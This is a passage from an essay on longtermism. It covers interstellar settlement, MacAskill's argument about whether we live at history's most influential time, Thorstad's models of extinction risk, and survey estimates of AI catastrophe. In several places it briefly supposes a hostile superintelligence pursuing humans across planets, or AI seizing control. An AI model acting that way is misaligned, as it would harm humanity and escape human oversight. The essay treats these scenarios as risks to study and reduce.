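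If they are right, our descendants' share would be at most about 0.15 per cent of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. Our extinction would matter less, because a neighbour would eventually take most of the space we left. How much less depends on whether the neighbour's civilisation would be as good as ours, which nobody can know. We would have more reason to hurry than in an empty universe, but a century is only one two-millionth of even 200 million years.

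The model infers a great deal from one planet and one date. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson responds to the astrophysicist David Kipping, who objects that the model assumes the same number of hard steps on every world. Hanson replies that the steps differ so much in difficulty that one number is probably far more common than the others. This makes a single number plausible, but the estimates from the two gaps, 4 steps and 12, are too far apart to be a good guide to what it is. A second dispute is about how to reason from our own position. *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* quotes Tristan Cook, who built his own version of the model and could not reproduce the finding that self-sampling implies expanding civilisations in our future.

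Newer work questions whether expansion would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that we would have noticed if many civilisations were capturing the light of whole galaxies, but could have missed machines that spread while using little energy. It suggests looking for small traces nearby, including alien objects on the Moon. Ord describes how a civilisation could also hide by postponing visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer get ahead of the civilisation's ships. Both ideas make the lack of visible signs weaker evidence that the universe is empty, but they also make expansion harder to test, since a quiet civilisation would look the same from here as no civilisation.

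### Objections to the journey

Many people who have thought about space settlement expect none of this to happen. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would need some 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Its speed is less than a thirtieth of what Ord gives for escaping our galaxy. Nobody has raised a child away from Earth, and nobody knows whether children would grow up healthy in weak gravity.

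The difficulty depends heavily on what makes the trip. Take a ship of 5,000 tonnes with people aboard, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, so that the nearest star is a little over 40 years away. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket for stopping, it would weigh 12.5 times as much at launch, and getting it up to speed would take at least

6.3 × 10⁷ × 4.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²² joules.

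Ord puts humanity's energy use at about 12 trillion watts, so that energy equals about 75 years of our total use. For a 30-gram probe, the equivalent is 14 seconds.

| Objection | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Air, food, medicine and gravity | Yes | No |
| Having and raising children on the way or on arrival | Yes | No |
| Radiation | Yes | Yes, though spare copies help |
| Dust | Yes | Yes, but a small probe is a smaller target |
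| Fuel for stopping | Yes, in huge amounts | Yes, in proportion to a much smaller payload |
| Parts wearing out over thousands or millions of years | Yes | Yes |
| Building an industry from bare rock | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping to the original purpose | Yes | Yes |

The strong objections in the first two rows make it doubtful that people like us will ever live around other stars. But they barely weaken premise 2, which concerns posthumans and allows for electronic ones. Ord and Rees both expect the longest journeys to be especially hard for biological beings.

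The most serious problem for machines is probably building an industry from rock. No one has made a device that can copy itself from raw materials, and today's computer chips come from factories that rely on thousands of suppliers. The acorn is weaker evidence than Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, since it grows in soil, air and water that other living things have shaped over billions of years. They acknowledge that an asteroid would be a harder place to start. If a 30-gram device is far too small, using the 500-tonne version lengthens the launch time from hours to thousands of years, which hardly matters over billions of years.

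We see no signs of other civilisations, which is some evidence that travel between stars is impossible. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that such travel is feasible and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that civilisations are common. If we would notice other civilisations whenever both were true, seeing none rules out one of four equally likely cases. Travel is feasible in only one of the remaining three, so its probability falls from a half to a third. If we instead start with a 90 per cent chance that civilisations are rare, it falls only to 47 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues' reasons for thinking that life may be very rare therefore also weaken this evidence against interstellar travel.

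The objections could also succeed in part. If dust or wear stops every probe between galaxies, the Milky Way still has about 250 billion stars. If nothing can cross between stars either, there is the Sun. At Bostrom's ten billion people to a star, habitats around it could support

10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁹ / 100 = 5 × 10¹⁷ lives

in the five billion years it has left. That is fifty times his estimate for the Earth alone, but it still requires people or machines to live permanently somewhere other than the Earth.

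## Whether people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live

If 5 × 10¹⁷ people could still live around the Sun alone, it would be an odd coincidence for the few billion alive today to have more say over the future than nearly all of them. The philosopher William MacAskill used this idea to argue against premise 3. He first made the argument in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and revised it for a paper in 2020 and a book chapter in 2022. He was also asking whether someone who cares about the far future should spend money on it now or invest the money for later generations to spend.

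### Spending now or investing

MacAskill defines influentialness as how much expected good someone can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. It depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they had said nothing. Influentialness also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential.

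Investing looks attractive because money compounds. At 5 per cent a year above inflation, a fund grows over two centuries by a factor of

1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000.

If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly than the fund, the fund's share of the economy rises sevenfold over 200 years. Waiting that long uses up almost none of a future that might last billions of years. This calculation leaves out the chance that someone will steal the fund, squander it or divert it to other purposes. A 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything would cut the fund's expected growth to a factor of about 300, which is still a strong reason to wait unless today's opportunities are far better than later ones will be.

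MacAskill knows of two views on which people alive now would be among the most influential who will ever live. One is that we live in a time of perils and that people today can do an unusual amount to reduce the danger. The other is that lock-in is close, most likely because of artificial intelligence. He asked how strong the evidence for either view would have to be, but did not examine that evidence in detail.

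### One in a million trillion

He tested the claim that we are among the most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. Under the self-sampling assumption, your chance of being one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million before you consider any evidence of how funny you are. Likewise, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people out of N is 10⁶/N.

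For N, MacAskill starts from 10¹⁶ future people on the Earth, the same figure as Bostrom's, and supposes that our descendants settle 0.1 per cent of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars with as many people at each:

10¹¹ × 0.001 × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁴ people.

That is a trillion trillion, so the prior is 10⁶/10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸, or one in a million trillion. This is about the probability of dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack.

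Evidence can make a claim with a low prior more probable. By Bayes's rule, the evidence multiplies the claim's prior odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The last column of the table shows the Bayes factor needed to raise the claim's probability to 10 per cent.

| People to compare ourselves with | Prior of being in the top million | Bayes factor needed |
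|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, if people settle the galaxy | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁴, a hundred trillion | 1 in 100 million | 10 million |
| 10¹¹, roughly the next thousand years | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

A medical trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology should count as stronger evidence than a single good trial. The Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so four decisive pieces would give a factor of 100 million. But arguments about AI that share the same assumptions are not independent, so their factors can't be multiplied in this way.

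The answer also depends on how long a period one considers. Premise 3 is about centuries, and a billion years contain ten million of them, so the prior that this one is the most influential is one in ten million. Among the next ten centuries, the prior is one in ten, so the claim needs no extraordinary evidence. MacAskill includes this thousand-year comparison because nobody can be sure of passing money on for longer than that.

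Toby Ord proposed a different prior, which gives earlier people a better chance of being the most influential. MacAskill objects that the result depends heavily on which group one considers, and that the prior would have placed the most influential people in the distant past. He also objects that it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". But there is a good reason to do so, because causing extinction or lock-in would stop later people from having much influence, whereas being funny doesn't stop later people from being funny.

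### If survival is in doubt

Mogensen (2022) argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that a vast number of people will live. Anyone who knew it to be true would therefore know that humanity survives, and would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction this century. Parfit meant almost the opposite, that this period is decisive because we might not survive it.

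The base-rate argument fails if its premise is weakened, to allow for a serious chance of early extinction, so that only the expected number of future people must be vast. Let N now be the number of people still to come, including those alive today, in millions. The self-sampling assumption sets the prior at the average of 1/N across possible futures, E(1/N), rather than at 1/E(N), where E means the expected value.

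Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, so that N is 7,700. If the other 90 per cent goes to MacAskill's trillion trillion people, N in that case is 10¹⁸. Then

- E(N) = 0.1 × 7,700 + 0.9 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷, so 1/E(N) ≈ 10⁻¹⁸;
- E(1/N) = 0.1/7,700 + 0.9/10¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

The correct prior is about one in 77,000, more than ten trillion times the first figure. The huge future dominates the average of N but adds almost nothing to the average of 1/N. MacAskill's 2019 post used the wrong average. He corrected it in March 2020 by assuming a long future from the start, an assumption that Mogensen rejects.

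The correction does not depend on a 10 per cent risk, since even a 0.1 per cent chance that this generation is the last would give a prior of one in 7.7 million. But nearly all of that probability comes from futures in which everyone dies soon, where you rank high mainly because there are so few later people to compare you with. A generation that could do nothing to prevent its own extinction would have no influence over the long future. Mogensen has shown that a low prior alone cannot rule out Parfit's claim, but whether people can reduce the danger is a separate question.

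### Why the claim looks fishy

MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy", which is different from unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has about one chance in 10⁶⁸, yet you would readily believe a jumbled order if you saw one. If the cards came out in perfect order, suit by suit, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them, because that order would be much less surprising in an unshuffled pack. Someone who concludes that they live at the most important time in history should likewise consider that they may have reasoned badly.

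He gives three reasons for that suspicion. People notice current events more easily than they imagine those of later centuries. Those who want governments to do more about extinction risk have a motive to find that risk high. And people have often thought their own time unique. Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher, urged his ruler to unify China because "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages."

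In the 2019 post, MacAskill puts rough numbers on this. Suppose people at the real hinge of history would certainly see signs of it, but people in one in every hundred other centuries would see equally convincing signs. The Bayes factor is then 1/0.01 = 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 only to about one in 1,000. He thought one century in a hundred was a cautious guess, given the birth of the great religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars.

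Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agrees that something is suspicious but thinks the suspicious part is how early we live. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion, yet we already believe we are among them. Roughly a tenth of all the people born so far are alive today. So even if this century were the most influential, being alive in it would be only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion.

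Shlegeris also thinks anyone looking at history from outside would expect the early part to matter most, because small populations die out easily and a civilisation spread across many stars is hard to destroy. Dangerous technology may also arrive before the technology that protects against it. He thinks someone who finds our position incredible should doubt that we are really early, because the future may be small, as in the doomsday argument, or we may be living in a simulation.

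MacAskill had raised the possibility that we live in a simulation in 2019. Historians study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, so descendants who simulated their past would probably simulate its most important period most often. Seeming to live in that period would then be some evidence of being simulated. That possibility would also weaken the case for preventing extinction, since the simulation might stop soon anyway and its makers could start another. MacAskill preferred the more ordinary explanation that some arguments for our importance are weak, and he left simulations out of the later paper.

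The assumption that our century is typical can also lead in opposite directions. The 2019 post supposed a one in 10,000 chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, or 10¹⁰ centuries. If every century carried the same risk of extinction, that risk would be

1 − (10⁻⁴)^(1/10¹⁰) ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in a billion. Shlegeris argues that it makes more sense to start with the present danger, because we know more about that than about the next trillion years. If the danger is about 0.1 per cent a century and stays there, humanity will last about a thousand centuries on average and has no vast future to influence. He accepts that MacAskill's revised argument avoids the first calculation. MacAskill said in reply that thinking about these questions had led him to put the existential risk from nuclear war this century below 0.1 per cent.

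### The educated European of 1600

MacAskill's second argument does not need a prior. He asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the world should have spent his money then or passed it on to us. Such a person probably believed that witches could summon storms, werewolves lived in Belgium and piles of straw produced mice. He could not have known how long the future might be, and could have done nothing about an asteroid or a supervolcano. He would also have thought slavery natural and regarded women and people of other religions as less important than Christian men. MacAskill would much rather this person had saved the money.

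The same comparison favours us over people in 1920 or 1970, though less clearly. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began serious work on the ethics of creating people only after Parfit's 1984 book. If people have become more influential as knowledge has grown, and knowledge keeps growing, people in the coming centuries should be more influential than we are.

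MacAskill illustrates the choice with someone who has a 60 per cent chance of using a resource well and could leave it to a future person with an 80 per cent chance. If s is the chance that the opportunity will still exist, waiting is worth 0.8 × s and acting now is worth 0.6, so waiting is better only when s is above 0.75. A 25 per cent chance that extinction or lock-in comes first would therefore cancel the benefit of better knowledge. The lesson of 1600 depends on whether extinction or lock-in is likely to come soon, which is the question in dispute.

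Mogensen finds the two arguments inconsistent. Self-sampling makes it unlikely that we are more influential than everyone before us, since at least 100 billion people have already lived, yet the argument from 1600 assumes that we are. That claim is also surprising, because people in the past shaped everything we have and can do, while we cannot affect them at all. MacAskill can defend it only by counting much of what past people did for us as investment.

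MacAskill counts both saving money and spending time on making more people into impartial altruists as investment. Yet he treats shaping a society's values through religious institutions in 1600 as a possible opportunity for direct spending, although this, like creating altruists, works by changing what later people care about. It would be natural to define investing as using resources for a benefit in the distant future, but that would make everything a longtermist does for the far future an investment, leaving no choice between investing and spending.

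Even with a clear definition, the trend might not help anyone decide whether to spend now or save. Suppose that £1 of direct spending could do 1 unit of good in 1600 and 100 today, and that investing £1 did as much good as spending it at each date. Influentialness would have risen a hundredfold, but there would be no reason to prefer saving. Mogensen points out that the decision depends on the difference between the good done by spending and the good done by investing, and MacAskill tracks only the first.

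Shlegeris objects that saving would itself put us in a special position. If money can compound for centuries, people who save early have far more power than almost anyone who will ever live. Anyone who distrusts the hinge-of-history claim because it makes us exceptional should distrust this plan too.

### One planet, growing fast

MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual in ways that anyone can check. Everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster could affect everyone and a message can reach almost anyone immediately. Civilisation is also small compared with what it could become. If people later settle 100 million planetary systems, each as rich as Earth is now, a given sum of money's share of total wealth will be 100 million times smaller than it is today.

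He thinks this is good evidence that we matter, but gives two reasons for caution. Spreading to other planets may not remove much danger, because a hostile artificial superintelligence could pursue people there. And the period in which one group can easily influence everyone else might last tens of thousands of years, since even a civilisation spread across the asteroid belt could send a message from one side to the other in about an hour.

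The speed of economic growth is harder to dismiss, because it cannot continue. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *This Can't Go On*, took a growth rate of 2 per cent a year, which doubles the economy about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would be

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. A high estimate of the galaxy's mass is 4.5 × 10¹² Suns. If all of it were hydrogen, the lightest element, the number of atoms would be

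4.5 × 10¹² × 2 × 10³⁰ / (1.67 × 10⁻²⁷) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁶⁹.

Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Growth should reach its limit sooner, because nothing from Earth could travel even a tenth of the way across the galaxy in 8,200 years. Robin Hanson had made a similar calculation using faster growth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a version in which the economy doubles every 15 years and grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years.

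Some readers replied that creativity might keep making life better without using more material. The American economy grew by about half in twenty years without using more energy. Karnofsky defended his position in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already accepted that supporting several economies on each atom was imaginable, but thought it would require greater changes than any in human history. Energy use would reach a limit much earlier. If it grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would equal the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

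If growth at today's rate can last at most another 82 centuries or so, this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. Growth might instead slow down, collapse or speed up. If the economy began doubling every year, it would reach the same limits in about 250 years, and this century could easily be the fastest-growing of all.

Fast growth matters because the inventions that decide the future are more likely to arrive while people are inventing things quickly. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential century falls in the period of fast growth, and that every century in it is equally likely. The chance for this century is then

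0.1 / 82 ≈ 0.0012,

or about one in 800. That is roughly 12,000 times the prior of one in ten million, and it is near the bottom of the range of 0.1 to 1 per cent that MacAskill gave in 2019 as his own unstable guess. It is still low because the argument doesn't favour this century over others in the next few thousand years. MacAskill adds that rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces the influence of the people who make them.

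### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill now gives the sceptical arguments much less weight. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted two ways of making predictions. People taking the "outside view" start from how unlikely it is to live at a crucial time and expect long trends to continue, while those taking the "inside view" try to understand the causes at work. He had informally compared predictions from each and thought the inside view had done better on the spread of Covid-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, did not share many of his views.

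He also argued that the next five to ten years "really are a special time" because investment in AI was growing so fast that AI would go from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If we start from the one in 800 probability based on growth alone, further evidence would need a Bayes factor of about 90 to make it 10 per cent likely that this is the most influential century. That is demanding, but far below ten million. A good forecasting record helps address the worry that people who reach this conclusion have reasoned badly. But the successes he listed were predictions about the next few years, which are much weaker evidence that anyone can recognise what will still matter in a million years.

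In 2020 MacAskill thought it "quite unlikely" that we live at the hinge of history. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of an essay he wrote with Guive Assadi in January 2026, calls lock-in or some other lasting effect on the path of civilisation "reasonably likely" this coming century, and at least as likely as extinction. The full essay, *Beyond Existential Risk*, suggests delaying some irreversible decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

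The choice between spending and investing also now covers a much shorter period. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note that MacAskill co-wrote, considers what to do if AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The resources of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, have grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, they would grow 2 to 6 times larger between 2027 and 2035, and 6 to 56 times larger between 2027 and 2045. Forethought concludes that researchers trying to stop AI from seizing control can probably do most if little time is left, whereas donors can do more if they have several years to spend their money well.

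## Whether the danger of extinction will pass

Donors who save and donors who spend at once both assume there is a long future to influence, but a high risk of extinction undermines that assumption. A one in six chance of humanity dying out this century makes reducing the risk look extremely urgent. But there is no vast future to lose if every later century is just as dangerous, because humanity will then almost certainly be gone within a few thousand years whatever anyone does now.

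*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) developed this point from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) took it further. For simplicity, the model counts only extinction as an existential catastrophe. Every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r.

### If every century is equally dangerous

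The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity reaches the end of it, the expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of one in six, that comes to (5/6)/(1/6) = 5 centuries.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth one century plus everything expected afterwards, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The gain is therefore

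f × r × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk of extinction is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century. Each percentage point removed is worth less when the risk is higher. Its value is 0.01 × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. That is half a century when the risk is 2 per cent, but only six years when it is one in six.

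This changes Bostrom's calculation that lowering existential risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that it treats extinction as a single hurdle, when humanity has to clear the hurdle again every century. On Bostrom's assumptions, a century contains 10⁹ lives. If the risk is one in six in every century, and the reduction applies only to this one, it is worth

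10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 60 lives.

The same correction can affect practical decisions. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending \$250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1 per cent, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on for a million years. With their highest estimate of that risk, 2 per cent a century, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents. Thorstad instead assumes a total risk from all causes of 20 per cent a century, which raises the cost to \$50, or to \$250 if the money reduces only this century's risk. For comparison, the best global health charities can add a year of life for about \$100.

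A long future requires an extinction risk far below any of these figures. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if the risk per century is a constant r, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − r)^10,000,000.

| Risk of extinction per century | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | less than 1 in 10^(790,000) |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 37 per cent |
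| 1 in 100 million | 90 per cent |

### If the danger passes

The calculation changes completely if we live in a time of perils, the limited dangerous period that Sagan described. Suppose that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one. Surviving this century is then worth v/10⁻⁶, or a million centuries, and one percentage point of safety now is worth

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 centuries.

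That is about 170,000 times the six years it was worth before. This century is no more dangerous than in the first calculation, so the whole difference comes from an assumption about later centuries.

The dangerous period also has to be short. Thorstad assumes a 20 per cent risk per century during this period, and calculates how many centuries of human life we gain by cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The last row applies his formula to a lower risk than he considered.

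| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 16,000 | 2,700 | 290 | 0.5 |

He compares the first column to a weekend in which you have a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, followed by a long and happy life. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. But if the danger lasts all year, you will almost certainly die anyway, and the money would do more good spent on enjoying the time you have.

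The requirement is less strict than the table suggests. In the table, the risk stays at 20 per cent until it suddenly drops, but a gradual decline would also be enough if it continued. If the risk starts at one in six and halves every century, humanity has a 70 per cent chance of never dying out. If it falls by only a tenth every century, the chance is still 17 per cent.

Faster growth in value would help less. If humanity spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the value of each century might grow with the cube of time. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 60 centuries like this one. The figure is this low because humanity would probably die out before spreading very far.

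### How high the risk is

Natural dangers are the easiest to estimate. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the risk each year is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, our species would have had a 10 per cent chance of lasting this long, and at 1 in 14,000, a one in a million chance. The true risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, which lowers the probable upper limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

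One objection is that humans could only have observed their own survival, because if they had gone extinct, nobody would be here to study the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the danger had been very high, any species that developed science would probably have done so early, after only a short history. In their simplest model, the bias from observing only survival changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias is severe only if science is very unlikely to arise early in a species' history, which they find implausible. Their limits also fit the fossil record of other mammals.

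However, this evidence cannot show that the risk is low enough for a vast future. A species would need to have survived for 2.3 billion years to be as confident that its risk is below one in ten million a century. The method also covers only dangers that have not grown. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the highest limit for natural causes.

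Estimates of the newer dangers rest mostly on judgement. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Most of this came from AI, which he put at one in ten, and engineered pandemics, at about one in thirty. He gave nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each, and all natural dangers together one in ten thousand.

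A forecasting tournament in 2022 compared specialists in these dangers with superforecasters. The two groups argued for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but hardly changed each other's minds (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about AI alone. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Such a disaster would usually fall well short of extinction.

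| Who, and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI disaster by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI disaster by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

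Some individual estimates are much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several, including those of Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade, and Irving puts it at about 50 per cent, with no date.

There is good reason not to rely heavily on any of these estimates, because they depend greatly on who is asked and how the question is worded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard debate on AI risk gave a median estimate between 40 and 60 per cent, while AI researchers had put the risk at 5 per cent when asked nearly the same question. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42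 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million.

Forecasters' track records do not settle who is right either. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and that accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on extinction. Both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

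For the long-run future, though, the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters matters less than whether the risk will fall. If the risk per century stayed constant at each group's median estimate, the specialists' 6 per cent would give an expected future of about 16 centuries. The superforecasters' 1 per cent would give 99 centuries, which is still only about twice the length of recorded history.

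### Reasons to expect a fall

Technology has made the present dangerous, and future technology will be more powerful. The simplest projection is therefore that the risk of extinction will rise, and anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why.

**Settling space.** Rees and others see space settlements as insurance, but Thorstad replies that they protect mainly against natural disasters. On Ord's figures, removing all natural risk would lower the total risk only from 16.67 per cent to 16.66. Thorstad, like MacAskill, doubts that settlers would be safe from a hostile superintelligence, and terrorists who killed everyone on Earth with a disease might be able to carry it to Mars too. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that a civilisation spread over many light years would have years of warning before a disaster arrived. Thorstad accepts this but thinks such a civilisation is many millennia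 away, so it could not end the danger soon.

Numbers help a great deal if the dangers are separate. If nine worlds each had an independent one in six chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all nine would be

(1/6)⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is the one in ten million that a billion-year future needs. Survivors could also resettle the worlds that failed. But if even 1 per cent of the danger could strike every world at once, the risk would stay above 1 in 600 a century however many worlds people settled.

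Sagan thought the danger came from humanity gaining power faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad finds this too vague to justify expecting a large fall in risk. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. For India and China, which each contain more than 15 per cent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Governments could also give future people more weight, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

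The argument about unity is weaker than it looks, because a motive twenty times stronger need not make the risk twenty times lower. Some dangers might almost disappear if all the major powers agreed to ban one kind of research, but neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such agreements would last for millions of years.

**Economic growth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model gives a more precise reason. The economy makes consumer goods, C, and safety, H, and the risk at any time is proportional to

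C^ε / H^β,

where ε and β measure how strongly each affects the danger. If both are 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves the risk. As people become richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while the lives they could lose become more valuable. They should therefore move more workers and researchers into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that, under a range of conditions, the best policy lets the risk rise for a time and then drives it towards zero fast enough to give a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and falls once people can afford to clean up.

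Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that consumption causes the danger. Engineered diseases and hostile AI come from advances in technology, and safety research can also create dangers. For instance, a system able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. In a later version of the model, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell let technology itself create the danger, and find that under the best policy the danger still rises and then falls.

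This answers part of the objection, but both versions of the model show what a society would do if it chose well. Real governments may spend too little, because safety benefits the whole world and each country has a reason to leave the spending to others. People who think the risk is high usually also believe that governments spend far too little on reducing it, so a model in which governments spend the right amount gives them little reason for optimism.

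**Protection by advanced AI.** Bostrom has suggested that a single authority, perhaps a superintelligent machine, could manage every other danger. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. This omission is a serious gap in his case. Of the four reasons, only this one could plausibly end the danger within decades and keep it very low afterwards.

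But AI is also the largest contributor to Ord's one-in-six estimate, so the proposed protection is itself a major source of risk. A guardian would also have to be extremely reliable. If it had a 1 per cent chance of failing fatally in each century, it would give humanity 99 more centuries on average, the same as the superforecasters' figure.

### How much a small chance of safety is worth

None of these reasons shows that the risk will fall to one in ten million, but a defender of the long future can reply that they don't have to. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

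When we are unsure how high the risk is, the lower estimates also have more effect on how long we should expect the future to last. Suppose we think the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The expected future is 1,000 years in the first case and 10,000 in the second, an average of 5,500. The constant risk that would give 5,500 years is about 0.018 per cent, much closer to the lower figure than to the higher one.

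A chance that the danger passes has the same effect on a larger scale. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that the risk will fall to one in a million after this century, one percentage point of safety now is worth at least

0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 centuries.

Thorstad would have to put the chance of such a fall below about one in 170,000 to bring this below the six years that safety is worth under a constant risk of one in six. His warning against granting "nontrivial" probabilities without evidence is fair, but Aschenbrenner's model and the arithmetic of separate worlds provide some evidence here. Going as low as one in 170,000 would require great confidence about politics and technology over many centuries. Still, anyone who relies on the 1 per cent should admit that they expect humanity to have no vast future, and that their argument depends on the unlikely case in which it does.

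### Unforeseen events

Even if the danger passes, present actions may stop making a difference. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, models this. Suppose that an action today makes a good state of the world slightly more likely. Each year afterwards there is a small chance, q, that some unforeseen event erases the difference. A later disaster might destroy what the action saved, or the good state might have come about anyway for other reasons. After t years, the expected difference is e^(−qt) of the original, so if every year is worth the same, the total effect equals 1/q years of the original difference.

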